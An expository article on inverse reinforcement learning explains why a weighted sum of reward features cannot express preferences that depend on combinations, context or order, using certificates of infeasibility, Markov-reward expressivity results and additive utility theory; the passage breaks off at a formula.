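# Preferences that a weighted sum of reward features cannot express: combinations, context and order

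## What does a linear reward model assume about preferences?

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program infers what a person wants from how the person behaves. Given records of someone driving, for example, the program searches for a reward function, a rule that gives every situation a number, that would make the driving sensible. A robot can then plan its actions to collect as much of the inferred reward as it can. Many methods narrow the search by describing each situation with a short list of measurements and assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of them. No choice of weights can express some ordinary preferences, such as wanting two things only together, liking speed on an open road but disliking it outside a school, or caring which of two jobs a helper does first.

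### The decision problem and its inverse

The standard setting is the Markov decision process, a model of an agent that makes a sequence of decisions. At each step the agent is in some state (for a car, its lane, its speed and the positions of other cars) and takes an action. The process then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A reward function assigns a number to each step. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives three forms for this function. The reward may depend on the state alone, on the state and the action, or on the state, the action and the next state. All three are Markov rewards, because earlier events cannot change them.

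A policy is a rule that assigns to each state either one action or a probability for each available action. To rank policies, we need a single number for each, usually the expected total of all rewards, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t, so at γ = 0.99 a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 per cent of its size. This expected discounted total is the value of the policy. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for a policy with the highest value.

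In the inverse problem, the program gets a model of the environment and demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of states and actions from a person or some other expert, and has to determine the reward function that the expert is optimising. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) takes this problem from a 1998 formulation by Stuart Russell. The answer is never unique, because a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal and is therefore consistent with any demonstration. Learning algorithms differ mainly in the extra criterion they use to choose among the candidate reward functions.

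Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, compare copying an expert's actions with learning the expert's reward, using the example of a robot that must cross a city quickly. A robot that has copied the expert's turns has no turn to repeat at an intersection the expert never visited. If it has instead learned to prefer roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, it can plan a route through streets it has never seen. The other alternative is to write the reward by hand, which is difficult. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, remark that they could both drive competently but did not believe they could specify a reward function for driving well.

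### The weighted sum and what follows from it

A feature is a number computed from the current state, or from the state and the action. In the driving simulator that Abbeel and Ng built, there were 15 of them: five showed which lane the car was in (counting off-road left and off-road right as lanes) and ten showed how far away the nearest car in that lane was. Stack the features into a vector φ(s), choose one weight for each, and the linear reward is

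R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s)

The weights are the same in every state. Abbeel and Ng scale each feature to lie between 0 and 1 and require the absolute values of the weights to sum to at most 1, which keeps the reward between −1 and 1. The feature span is the set of all rewards that some choice of weights can produce.

The form has a consequence on which much of the field rests. Write V(π) for the value of a policy π and s₀, s₁, s₂, … for the states it passes through. Then

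V(π) = E[ Σ γ^t R(s_t) ]

= E[ Σ γ^t w·φ(s_t) ]

= w · E[ Σ γ^t φ(s_t) ]

= w · μ(π)

The second line substitutes the linear reward. The third moves w outside the sum and the expectation, which is valid because w does not vary with the state or the time step. The remaining expectation is μ(π), the vector of feature expectations. Each entry is the expected discounted total of one feature under the policy.

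A three-step drive illustrates the identity. The two features are "in the right lane" and "in a collision", with weights 0.3 and −0.7, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The car starts in the right lane, hits another car there one step later, and is in the middle lane with no collision at the third step. The discounted total is 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 for the right lane and 0.9 for collisions, so the value is 0.3 × 1.9 − 0.7 × 0.9 = −0.06. Adding up the discounted rewards step by step gives the same value, 0.3 + 0.9 × (0.3 − 0.7) + 0 = −0.06.

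### Why designers use it

One reason is economy. The space of all possible reward functions is extremely large, and *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (2018) gives that as the reason why a linear combination of features is the common choice. In one of Abbeel and Ng's experiments the agent moved on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, which has 16,384 states. They divided the grid into 64 square regions and used one feature per region, so the learner had 64 weights to find instead of 16,384 separate rewards. Fewer weights also means fewer demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng prove that, to come within ε of the expert's value with probability at least 1 − δ, it suffices to observe

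m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

demonstrations, where k is the number of features. The number of states appears nowhere in the formula. The bound is a cautious one, too: on the grid, a few demonstrations were enough to bring the learner's performance close to the expert's.

A person can also read a short list of weights. Abbeel and Ng tested their method in a driving simulator, where one of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles. When the driver avoided collisions and favoured the right lane, the weights behind the selected policy were about −0.077 for a collision, −0.044 for leaving the road on the left, 0.032 for the right lane and 0.008 for each of the other two lanes. When the driver tried to hit as many cars as possible, the collision weight was 0.234. These weights look right, but Abbeel and Ng caution that their theory makes no guarantee about any particular set of weights.

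What the theory does guarantee concerns behaviour, and it is probably the strongest argument for the linear form. Suppose a learner finds a policy whose feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the expert's. The value identity and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then give

|V(learner) − V(expert)| = |w·(μ(learner) − μ(expert))| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(learner) − μ(expert)‖ ≤ ε

for every weight vector of length at most 1. The expert's true weights are among those vectors, so the learner does about as well as the expert by the expert's own standard, and nobody has to know what the weights are. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the same reasoning to justify matching feature expectations as a definition of similar behaviour, and Gammelli and colleagues still teach it as the basis of the subject. Many different policies can share the same feature expectations,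 as Osa and colleagues point out. If the reward is linear this does no harm to the expert's interests, since all of those policies have the same value.

### Two assumptions about the person

That whole argument depends on the true reward lying in the feature span. This is a substantive claim about what the person cares about, and it has two parts.

One assumption of a linear reward model is that each feature contributes the same amount whatever the other features are. Raising φ₁ by one unit always adds w₁ to the reward. Consider a person who wants tea, which takes a tea bag and hot water in the same cup. Let b be 1 when the cup holds a tea bag and h be 1 when it holds hot water, and 0 otherwise. Under a linear reward, adding the tea bag must be worth as much in an empty cup as in a cup of hot water, but this person values it only if the cup has hot water. Two features interact when the effect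 of one depends on the value of the other, as they do here.

The same failure affects the matching guarantee. One robot might make tea on a random half of mornings and leave the cup empty on the rest, while a second serves a dry tea bag on half the mornings and plain hot water on the other half. Both put a tea bag in the cup half the time and hot water in the cup half the time, so both have feature expectations of (0.5, 0.5) for a morning, and every linear reward on b and h values them equally. A learner could therefore match the first robot's feature expectations exactly and never make a cup of tea, because feature expectations record how often each feature occurs but not which features occur together.

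A linear reward model also assumes that contributions add up over time, whatever came before. At step t the agent receives γ^t w·φ(s_t), and time affects this amount only through the discount γ^t. A visit to the ward earns the same reward whether or not the robot stopped at the pharmacy first, as long as the current state is the same. This assumption comes from the Markov reward, not from the weights. A neural network that maps the current state to a reward makes the same assumption, even though it can represent interactions of any complexity.

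### Three ways to fall outside the model

A preference can therefore escape a linear reward for different reasons, and the remedies differ as well. It helps to ask what is missing.

In the tea example, the features include both ingredients but not their product. The person's reward is b × h, which no weights on b and h can reproduce. Adding b × h as a feature solves the problem, with a weight of 1 on it and 0 on everything else. The reward is not linear in the tea bag and the water, but it is linear in the expanded set of features, so the value identity and the matching guarantee hold again.

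In other cases the features lack the variable that describes the context. A household robot may have a feature for moving fast, v, but none for whether a child is in the room. Suppose its owner has a context-dependent preference, liking speed in an empty room and disliking it equally when a child is present. The weight on v would have to be positive in some states and negative in others, but a linear reward gives v a single fixed weight. Adding a context variable c (1 when a child is present, 0 otherwise) is necessary but not sufficient, because a separate weight on c would only reward or punish the child's presence. The features must also include the product v × c. With weights of 1 on v and −2 on v × c, moving fast is worth 1 in an empty room and −1 when a child is present. These features can be computed only if the state records whether a child is present, so the robot needs a sensor that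 detects this.

The remaining possibility is that the state does not record the past. Suppose a nurse wants a delivery robot to visit the pharmacy before the ward, and the state consists only of the robot's position. A robot in the ward is then in the same state whether or not it went to the pharmacy first. Every feature is computed from the current state, so the features, and any products or other functions of them, have the same values in both cases. The nurse's preference is history-dependent, so adding features of position will not capture it. Adding one bit to the state to record whether the robot has been to the pharmacy solves this, but doubles the number of states. The preference then becomes a combination, as in the tea example, so the features must also include the product of being in the ward and having the bit set.

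### Inexpressible relative to what

How much a linear reward model restricts the preferences it can express depends on whether the features are fixed. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) states that a linear reward does not limit expressiveness, because the features themselves may be nonlinear functions of the state. This is correct when the designer is free to choose the features. In *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Levine, Popović and Koltun take the features as given, and correctly write that linear methods are not sufficiently expressive when the reward is not linear in those features. A preference is therefore inexpressible only relative to a particular feature set, and a formal proof that no weights fit has to show that the preference lies outside that set's span.

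Abbeel and Ng note that with a separate feature for every state-action pair, a linear learner can represent any reward that depends on the state and the action. If the reward depends only on the state, one indicator per state is enough. On their grid, that would mean 16,384 features instead of 64, and with a 5 per cent allowance for failure, their formula then requires about 440 times as many demonstrations. The weight on one state's indicator also carries no information about any other state, so the learner loses the ability to plan through unfamiliar streets, which was a main reason for learning a reward. And because the indicators still depend only on the current state, they cannot express the nurse's preference. Osa and colleagues treat the choice between linear and nonlinear as a design decision and recommend the most parsimonious representation that is expressive enough. That seems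 sound, but the designer still has to work out which representations are expressive enough.

### What a misfit costs

If the true reward is close to a weighted sum of the features, the learner's extra loss is limited. The true reward is then w·φ(s) + e(s), where e(s) is the residual left after the best linear fit. Abbeel and Ng state that their learner does worse than the expert by at most an amount proportional to the largest residual in any state. A residual of size e can count against the learner at every step, once through the states it visits and once through the states the expert visits, so the extra loss can reach 2e/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99 that is 200 times the residual. With a residual of 0.05, the possible loss is 10, on a scale where the best attainable value is 100. For the tea drinker, no weights on b and h bring the largest residual below 1/3, so the possible loss is about 67 and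 the bound guarantees very little.

A bound of this kind describes the worst case, and a reward model that fits poorly can still produce good behaviour. A robot with a weight of 1/3 on the tea bag and 1/3 on the hot water has the wrong reward in three of the four possible situations, but it will still make tea if both ingredients are at hand and using them carries no penalty.

For this reason experimenters usually score the behaviour that a learned reward produces. The common measure is the expected value difference:

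EVD = V(π*) − V(π̂)

Here π* is the best policy under the true reward, π̂ is the best policy under the learned reward, and both are evaluated under the true reward. Levine and colleagues describe the result as a measure of how suboptimal the learned policy is. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process* (2015) uses the same formula, and *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that it allows comparison between methods whose rewards have different functional forms. Arora and Doshi explain why more obvious measures mislead. Comparing the rewards directly is unreliable because doubling a reward everywhere changes its values but not the best policy, while two rewards that agree almost everywhere can lead to very different behaviour. Counting the states in which two policies choose different actions can also mislead, because a single wrong action in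 a crucial state may ruin the task.

A serious limitation of the expected value difference is that calculating it requires the true reward. This is easy in a simulated world where the experimenter wrote the reward, but a human demonstrator's reward is usually unknown. In Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment, the drivers never specified a reward, so the researchers could only compare feature expectations and judge by eye whether the learned driving resembled the demonstrated style.

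## How can one prove that no weights fit a preference?

A few stated preferences can be enough to prove that no weights fit a person's preferences, even if the person's whole reward function is unknown. Anyone can check the proof by addition.

### Adding up the differences

Suppose a person prefers option A to option B. Weights w agree with this if w·φ(A) > w·φ(B), which is the same as w·d > 0, where d = φ(A) − φ(B) is the feature difference. A list of m preferences gives m differences d₁, …, d_m, and we want to know whether a single w makes every product positive. Gordan's theorem, which Border (2020), in *Inequalities and alternatives*, dates to 1873, answers the question. Exactly one of these statements is true:

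- There are weights w with w·dᵢ > 0 for every i.
- There are multipliers p₁, …, p_m, none negative and not all zero, with p₁d₁ + … + p_m d_m = 0.

Preferences with such multipliers form a certificate of infeasibility. The two statements cannot both hold, because taking the dot product of the zero sum with w would give 0 = p₁(w·d₁) + … + p_m(w·d_m), and the right-hand side would be positive. The harder half of the theorem is that one of them always holds. Border's geometric explanation is that if no such multipliers exist, the differences all lie strictly on one side of some plane through the origin, and a vector at right angles to that plane gives the weights.

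Take a window with two curtains. Let x be 1 when the left curtain is open and y be 1 when the right one is open, and 0 otherwise. Someone who wants both curtains open or neither has the "both or neither" reward, which is 1 if x = y and 0 if x ≠ y. Two of this person's preferences make a certificate:

(1,1) over (1,0) gives the difference (0,1)

(0,0) over (0,1) gives the difference (0,−1)

With a multiplier of 1 on each difference, the sum is (0,0). The weight on y would have to be positive to satisfy one preference and negative to satisfy the other. A constant bonus in every state would not help, because it cancels out of each difference.

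The same certificate can be explained without algebra. The preferred options, (1,1) and (0,0), form one pile, and the rejected options, (1,0) and (0,1), form another. Each pile contains one open left curtain and one open right curtain, so every weighted sum gives the piles the same total. But weights that fit the preferences would give the first pile a higher total, because the person prefers each option in it to its partner in the second.

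A certificate can stop holding when features are added. With the product xy as a third feature, the two differences become (0,1,1) and (0,−1,0), which no longer cancel, and the weights −1, −1 and 2 satisfy both preferences. Other certificates hold whatever features are added. If a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the three differences add up to zero for any set of features, so the problem is in the stated preferences rather than the feature list.

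Ties can also help prove that no weights fit. The tea drinker prefers tea to each of the other three cups, and equal positive weights on the two ingredients agree with all three preferences. But no weights fit if the drinker also considers plain hot water and an empty cup equally good. That tie has the difference (0,1), so the weight on hot water must be zero, but preferring tea to a dry tea bag has the same difference and requires the weight to be positive. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Motzkin transposition theorem* gives the general result, of which Gordan's theorem is a special case. Multipliers on ties may have either sign, those on "at least as good" statements cannot be negative, and at least one strict preference must have a positive multiplier.

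The test also works for whole policies. The value of a policy under a linear reward is w·μ(π), so differences in feature expectations replace differences in features. A single preference can then be enough to prove that no weights fit. For example, the tea drinker prefers one of two robots with equal feature expectations, but any weights give both robots the same value.

### Three standards of fit

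Before calling a preference inexpressible, we have to decide what a learned reward must reproduce to count as expressing it. The strictest standard requires it to equal the true reward in every state. A weaker standard requires it to rank any two policies as the true reward does, and a still weaker one requires only the same optimal policy. A reward that meets one standard also meets the weaker ones, but a reward can fail the strictest and still rank policies correctly in a particular environment.

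For example, a manager might give a robot a reward of 1 for each parcel it picks up, while the only available feature records when the robot hands a parcel over. Picking up is not a multiple of handing over, so the true reward is outside the feature span. But if every hand-over in this building comes exactly one step after a pick-up, a weight of 1/γ on hand-overs gives every policy its true value. At γ = 0.9, a pick-up at step 4 is worth 0.9⁴, or about 0.656, and the hand-over at step 5 contributes 0.9⁵/0.9, the same amount. In a building where the robot could leave with the parcel instead of handing it over, the two rewards would rank some policies differently.

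This is a case of potential-based shaping, which *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) traces to a 1999 result. Potential-based shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′, where Φ is any function of the state. Over a whole run the additions cancel except for −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every policy that starts in s₀, so the ordering does not change. Additions of another form can change the ordering. In Abel and Ho's example, a runner rewards herself for improving on yesterday's time but does not penalise herself for getting slower, so her best plan is to slow down and improve again, over and over.

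An environment can also make a certificate irrelevant by ruling out the options it uses. If the left curtain has jammed open, only (1,1) and (1,0) remain, and a weight of 1 on y ranks them correctly. A proof about policies therefore has to specify the environment as well as the features.

### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

The cases so far have used only a few features. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, studied the most general case, in which the designer may assign any reward to each combination of current state, action and next state. If no such assignment can express a task, no weighted sum of features of the current step can express it either.

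Abel and colleagues consider three kinds of task. A set of acceptable policies divides the deterministic policies into good and bad ones. A reward expresses the set if all the good policies tie for the highest value from the start state; a looser version lets the good policies differ in value as long as each has a higher value than every bad one. A policy ordering ranks policies in more detail and may leave some pairs unranked. A trajectory ordering ranks sequences of states and actions of a fixed length, and can capture instructions such as reaching the goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, a subgoal within twenty. For each kind, they prove that in some environment there is a task that no Markov reward expresses.

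One of their examples fails trivially, because the two policies it is meant to separate differ only in a state that the agent never reaches. The more interesting example has two states and two actions, and the agent must choose each action in exactly one state. Write π₁₂ for the policy that takes action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second. The good policies are π₁₂ and π₂₁, and the bad ones are π₁₁ and π₂₂, so the preference is an exclusive-or, the opposite of "both or neither".

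The failure is easiest to see if the agent moves back and forth between the states whatever it does. Let n₁ and n₂ be the discounted numbers of visits to the two states, and let rᵢ(a) be the reward for action a in state i. Then

V(π₁₂) + V(π₂₁) = n₁r₁(1) + n₂r₂(2) + n₁r₁(2) + n₂r₂(1) = V(π₁₁) + V(π₂₂)

If a reward gave both good policies higher values than both bad ones, the left-hand side of the equation would be larger than the right. The two sides are equal, so no such reward exists. The equation is therefore a certificate when the features are indicators, one for each state-action pair.

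Abel and colleagues show that no Markov reward can express the preference in this example, whatever the transition rule or discount factor. This is because an agent can get from any policy to an optimal one by changing its action in one state at a time, without the value ever falling. The good policies π₁₂ and π₂₁ differ in both states, so any route between them passes through π₁₁ or π₂₂, which would then be at least as good as one of the good policies. A Markov reward can express a set of acceptable policies only if single changes of action connect them.

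The same argument shows that no reward can express even the simple task of always moving in the same direction on a grid where the state is the agent's position. There are four good policies (always left, always right, always up and always down), and any two of them differ in every cell. A reward that made always-left and always-up both optimal would also make optimal every policy that moves left in some cells and up in others. The task becomes expressible only if the state also records the agent's initial direction.

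### Deciding the question by linear programming

A designer does not have to find a certificate by hand. Abel and colleagues give an algorithm that takes an environment and a task and returns either a suitable reward or the answer that none exists. For a set of acceptable policies it works as follows:

1. List the "fringe", the bad policies that differ from some good policy in exactly one action.
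2. For every good policy and every fringe policy, compute the discounted expected number of visits to each state. A policy's value is the sum of these counts multiplied by the unknown rewards.
3. Require all the good policies to have equal value and every fringe policy to fall short of them by at least ε.
4. Solve for the rewards that make ε as large as possible. If ε is positive, return the rewards; otherwise no reward expresses the task.

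Checking the fringe is enough because any sequence of improvements from a bad policy to the optimum must pass through it. An environment with four states and three actions has 81 deterministic policies, but a single good policy has only eight neighbours.

The same procedure works with a fixed feature list if k weights replace the unknown rewards and feature expectations replace the visit counts. When no weights fit, the solver's dual solution supplies the multipliers for a certificate. The running time is polynomial in the size of the task as the designer writes it down, but a complete ordering of policies in a large environment would be too long to write out. Abel and colleagues also show that the problem becomes NP-hard if the reward can take only finitely many values, which means that nobody knows an efficient general method for solving it.

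They used the algorithm to estimate how common inexpressible tasks are. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies and counted how many a reward could express. By default, the environments had four states, three actions, random transitions and a discount factor of 0.95. They varied six properties, including the number of states, the number of acceptable policies and how different those policies were. In nearly all cases, some of the sets could not be expressed, and the share that could be expressed fell as the acceptable policies became more numerous or more different. Rewards could express the looser version of the task more often than the version that requires exact ties.

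These shares are not estimates of how many human preferences are inexpressible. Two policies drawn at random from the 81 differ, on average, in between two and three of the four states, and the connection argument shows that policies this far apart can make a preference inexpressible. The policies people actually want are presumably more alike. The experiment supports a more modest claim by Abel and colleagues, that inexpressible tasks also occur outside specially constructed examples.

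In a second experiment, they checked that an agent could learn from a reward the algorithm had designed. The environment was a small textbook grid with a goal, a fire and a 35 per cent chance of slipping sideways. The two acceptable policies were extremely cautious near the fire. Over 50 runs with the designed reward, a standard learning algorithm quickly found one of these policies. The usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire led to slightly different behaviour.

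Some finite environments have no inexpressible set of policies. If there is only one state, for example, a reward can make any chosen set of actions the best. Later accounts sometimes overstate the main theorem, as Abel and Ho do when they say informally that every finite environment has such a set. They also describe a fuller answer that Bowling and colleagues published in 2023. Under two assumptions about how preferences over policies relate to preferences over outcomes, a Markov reward can represent a preference exactly when the preference satisfies the four classical axioms of expected utility and a fifth about how delay affects a preference between two futures.

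### One reward for several environments

A reward that works in one environment may fail in another, even if the task can be expressed in each. Abel and colleagues prove this with two environments in which the actions have opposite effects. The agent should take action 1 in state A and action 2 in state B. In the first environment, action 1 means staying put and action 2 means switching states, so the task amounts to preferring state A. In the second, the same task amounts to preferring state B, and no single reward on states can express both preferences.

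Their proof covers only rewards that depend on the state alone. A reward that penalises the wrong action directly would work in both environments. But many feature lists, including the one in Abbeel and Ng's driving simulator, describe only states, so the restriction is realistic.

Skalse and Abate (2024) found a related problem in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* with instructions about what the agent could do, such as always being able to return to the start. In any one environment, a designer can work out which states allow a return and write an ordinary reward accordingly. But no single ordinary reward gives the right ordering in every environment, unless the instruction's dependence on the environment is vacuous.

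### Combining several rewards

Skalse and Abate's main theorem is about objectives that depend on several rewards at once. Let R₁, …, R_k be the rewards, say for safety, speed and energy use, and let Jᵢ(π) be the expected discounted total of reward i under policy π. An objective is any rule that uses these k totals to order the policies. Skalse and Abate prove that if some single Markov reward produces the same ordering as the objective, then a weighted sum w₁R₁ + … + w_kR_k does too.

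The proof uses the fact that each reward's total is a linear function of how often the policy makes each possible step. Two policies with the same k totals must tie under the objective, and therefore under the single reward. Randomised policies can vary their visit counts slightly in every direction the environment allows, so any change in those counts that leaves all k totals the same must also leave the single reward's total the same. By linear algebra, the single reward's total is then a weighted sum of the k totals. Skalse and Abate note that this resembles a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which derives a weighted sum of individual utilities from similar assumptions about a group.

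The theorem applies to reward features if each feature is treated as one of the k rewards, so that the totals are the feature expectations. If a person's ordering of policies depends only on these totals, replacing the weighted sum with a neural network gains nothing, because any ordering that the network could express exactly can also be expressed with some set of weights. This does not apply to the "both or neither" reward, because its ordering of policies depends on more than these totals.

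For example, the theorem rules out a worst-case objective, which ranks policies by their lowest total. Suppose policy A earns totals of (4,0), policy B earns (0,4), and policy C flips a coin in the first state to choose between them, for expected totals of (2,2). The lowest totals are 0, 0 and 2, so C ranks above both A and B. Subtracting A's and B's totals from C's gives (−2,2) and (2,−2), which add up to zero, so no weights can make C score higher than both. The same is true of any Markov reward, because C's value is always the average of A's and B's. Skalse and Abate show that worst-case objectives are inexpressible unless one of the rewards has the lowest total under every policy.

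Lexicographic objectives cannot be expressed as a weighted sum for a different reason. A hospital might rank its robot's policies by safety and consider speed only to break exact ties. If safety has 1,000 times the weight of speed, a policy that is 0.001 less safe and 2 units faster still scores higher. Raising the weight does not help, because randomised policies can make the loss of safety arbitrarily small while keeping most of the gain in speed. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward can express a lexicographic objective if at least two of its rewards are non-trivial and are neither equivalent nor exact opposites. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, give a condition under which preferences require a reward with two components, one of which takes absolute priority.

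A finite list of lexicographic preferences never proves that no weights fit, because a large enough weight on safety agrees with every entry. A large enough weight also reproduces the whole ordering over deterministic policies, since a finite environment has finitely many of them. In practice, then, a lexicographic preference is much less of a problem for a linear reward than "both or neither", for which two comparisons are enough to prove that no weights fit.

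### If only the optimal policy has to be right

Most of these difficulties disappear under the weakest standard if the reward can be any function of state and action. Skalse and Abate note that a reward of 0 for the prescribed action in each state and −1 for every other action makes any deterministic policy optimal. A reward still cannot express a set of policies that does not come from choosing freely among the permitted actions in each state, such as "always move in the same direction". It also cannot make a randomised policy, such as playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, the only optimal one.

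When the feature list is fixed, Gordan's theorem gives a test: no weights make a policy strictly better than every alternative in a list if and only if its feature expectations are a weighted average of theirs. Suppose someone prefers a bath at 38 degrees to one at 30 or 46, and temperature is the only feature. Since 38 is the average of 30 and 46, the differences are 8 and −8, and no weight makes both positive. In the curtain example, the four arrangements are the corners of a square, so any one of them can be made the best by some choice of weights, but no weights put both matching arrangements above both mismatched ones. The weights a learner then settles on depend on the method.

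Skalse and Abate nevertheless prefer the ordering standard, because an agent in a complex environment rarely finds the optimal policy, so the reward has to rank the imperfect ones it does find. The ordering also matters when the best outcome becomes impossible. With a weight of 1 on each open curtain, a robot will open both, as its owner wants. If the left curtain jams shut, the same weights make the robot open the right one, though the owner would rather have both closed.

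## What goes wrong when features matter only in combination?

A tea drinker is rewarded only when a tea bag and hot water are in the same cup, and no weighted sum of the two ingredients reproduces that reward. Weighted sums fail in different ways for other combinations, and two yes-or-no features are enough to show the differences.

### Four outcomes and one test

Let features x and y each be 1 when present and 0 when absent, so that (1,0) means x without y. Consider three people besides the tea drinker. A walker expecting rain wants an umbrella or a raincoat and gains nothing more from having both. A ward manager wants exactly one of two nurses on night duty, because having neither leaves the patients without help and having both leaves the day shift short-staffed. A guest with a peanut allergy values dinner only if it contains no peanuts. The guest's preference is a veto, meaning that one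 violation cancels all value.

| Preference (x, y) | (0,0) | (1,0) | (0,1) | (1,1) | Interaction | Can a linear reward pick a best outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both (tea bag, hot water) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes, (1,1) |
| Either (umbrella, raincoat) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | Yes, but it cannot make all three best outcomes tie above (0,0) |
| Exactly one (first nurse, second nurse) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 | Yes, but it cannot rank both best outcomes above the other two |
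| Veto (dinner, peanuts) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Yes, (1,0) |

The interaction column gives the result of a test:

R(1,1) − R(1,0) − R(0,1) + R(0,0)

This is the effect of adding y when x is present, minus the effect of adding y when x is absent. For a linear reward with weights w₁ and w₂ and a constant c, it equals (c + w₁ + w₂) − (c + w₁) − (c + w₂) + c, which is always zero. Any other result proves that R is not linear in x and y. If both features are yes-or-no, a result of zero also proves that R is linear, because R then equals R(0,0) plus a fixed amount for each feature present. A nonzero result is the weight to give the product xy when adding it as a third feature.

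The sign of the interaction depends on how the designer codes the features, but recoding can never make the interaction zero. If y means "free of peanuts" instead of "contains peanuts", the guest's veto becomes a "both" preference and the interaction changes from −1 to 1.

In every row, some linear reward picks a best outcome when all four are available without penalty. Linear rewards can go wrong when some outcomes are unavailable or carry a penalty. The walker's robot needs a positive weight on raincoats to prefer a raincoat to nothing. With that weight, it will fetch a raincoat even when the walker already has an umbrella, as long as the penalty for the trip is smaller than the weight. For the ward, weights of 1 on the first nurse and −1 on the second correctly put the first nurse on duty alone. If the first nurse is ill, the same weights leave the ward empty, because they rank an empty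 ward above having the second nurse on duty alone.

### Credit for half-finished work

Suppose a learner fits a linear reward by least squares to the tea drinker's true rewards, with all four kinds of cup equally common in the data. Cups with a tea bag average a reward of 1/2 and cups without one average 0, so the tea bag gets a weight of 1/2. Hot water gets the same weight for the same reason. The true rewards average 1/4, so the constant must be −1/4 to give the fitted rewards the same average.

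The fit scores an empty cup at −0.25, a dry tea bag or plain hot water at 0.25, and tea at 0.75. Each score is wrong by 0.25. No linear reward can get its largest error below 0.25, because the four errors, combined with the signs of the test, must add up to the interaction of 1. Without the constant, the largest error is at least 1/3. The fit also scores a dry tea bag half a point above an empty cup, although the drinker has no use for either.

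Suppose the robot is in a building with two vending machines and can use one of them. The first always dispenses a dry tea bag, (1,0). The second dispenses a cup of tea 40 per cent of the time and otherwise nothing. The fitted reward is 0.25 for the first machine and an expected 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × (−0.25) = 0.15 for the second, so the robot takes the tea bag. The drinker's true reward is then 0, whereas the second machine would have given an expected 0.4.

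The robot will make this mistake until the tea machine works more than half the time. For any positive weights, the robot prefers the gamble to a sure tea bag when the chance of tea exceeds w₁/(w₁ + w₂), and prefers it to sure hot water when the chance exceeds w₂/(w₁ + w₂). Both thresholds should be zero, but they always add up to 1, so a designer who lowers the weight on tea bags to correct the first choice makes the second one worse.

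Effort can have the same effect as risk. Suppose the effort of fetching the tea bag subtracts 0.2 from the value of the outcome, and the effort of boiling the water subtracts 0.6. Making tea is worthwhile, with a net value of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. But the fitted weighted sum adds 0.5 for each ingredient, so the robot fetches the tea bag and doesn't boil the water. The drinker gets a dry tea bag, with a net value of −0.2.

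The error does not show when (1,1) is certain and free, because any positive weights then lead the robot to make tea. Demonstrations from a well-stocked kitchen do not reveal it either, because the person always uses both ingredients and never has to choose between half a cup of tea and a chance of a whole one.

### When a sum can represent preferences

Economists and decision theorists have studied this problem as additive utility. In *Topological Methods in Cardinal Utility Theory*, Debreu (1959) examined when preferences over several independent factors are additive. The central condition is preferential independence. A group of attributes is preferentially independent of the rest if a person ranks its possible values the same way whatever the other attributes are. If this holds for every group, at least three attributes matter, and preferences vary continuously, then a sum of one function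 per attribute represents the person's ranking. The continuity condition suits quantities of goods better than yes-or-no features, for which a certificate of infeasibility is a more direct test.

All four preferences in the table violate preferential independence, the tea drinker's because a tea bag matters only in hot water.

Passing this test is not enough for a reward, because a policy's value is an average over chance events as well as a total over time. *Graphical models for preference and utility* (Bacchus and Grove, 1995) gives an example with two attributes, health and wealth. Having both is worth 5, health alone 2, wealth alone 1 and neither 0. Weights of 2 on health and 1 on wealth rank these outcomes correctly, but the interaction is 5 − 2 − 1 + 0 = 2. If two separate coin flips decide health and wealth, the expected utility is 2. If a single flip gives either both or neither,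 it is 2.5. Each attribute has a probability of one half in both gambles, so any weighted sum gives the two gambles the same expected value.

Additive independence, which rules out such cases, requires a person to be indifferent between any two gambles that give each attribute's values the same probabilities, even if they combine the attributes differently. Bacchus and Grove state that this condition holds exactly when the person's utility is a sum of one function per attribute. For yes-or-no features, that sum is a linear reward plus a constant.

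Bacchus and Grove draw on Keeney and Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976) for a weaker condition, utility independence. It requires only that preferences between gambles on some attributes do not depend on the fixed values of the others. Health and wealth meet it, because the person always wants a higher chance of each. When every group of attributes meets it, utility is either a sum, or a product plus a constant. In this example, utility is a product minus 1, where the product starts at 1, triples with health and doubles with wealth.

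Taking logarithms turns that product into a sum and preserves the ranking of sure outcomes, but it changes the attitude to risk. The logarithms of 6, 3, 2 and 1 have the same average as the logarithms of 6 and 1, so the new reward would rate the two gambles equally, although the person prefers the single flip.

### Adding terms only for features that interact

The alternative to a plain sum need not be a separate number for every outcome. With 20 yes-or-no features there are 1,048,576 outcomes, and most features probably do not interact with most others. Bacchus and Grove therefore define generalised additive independence. The designer lists groups of attributes, which may overlap, and the person must be indifferent between any two gambles that have the same joint probabilities within each group. Utility then has the form

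u = f₁(Z₁) + f₂(Z₂) + … + f_k(Z_k)

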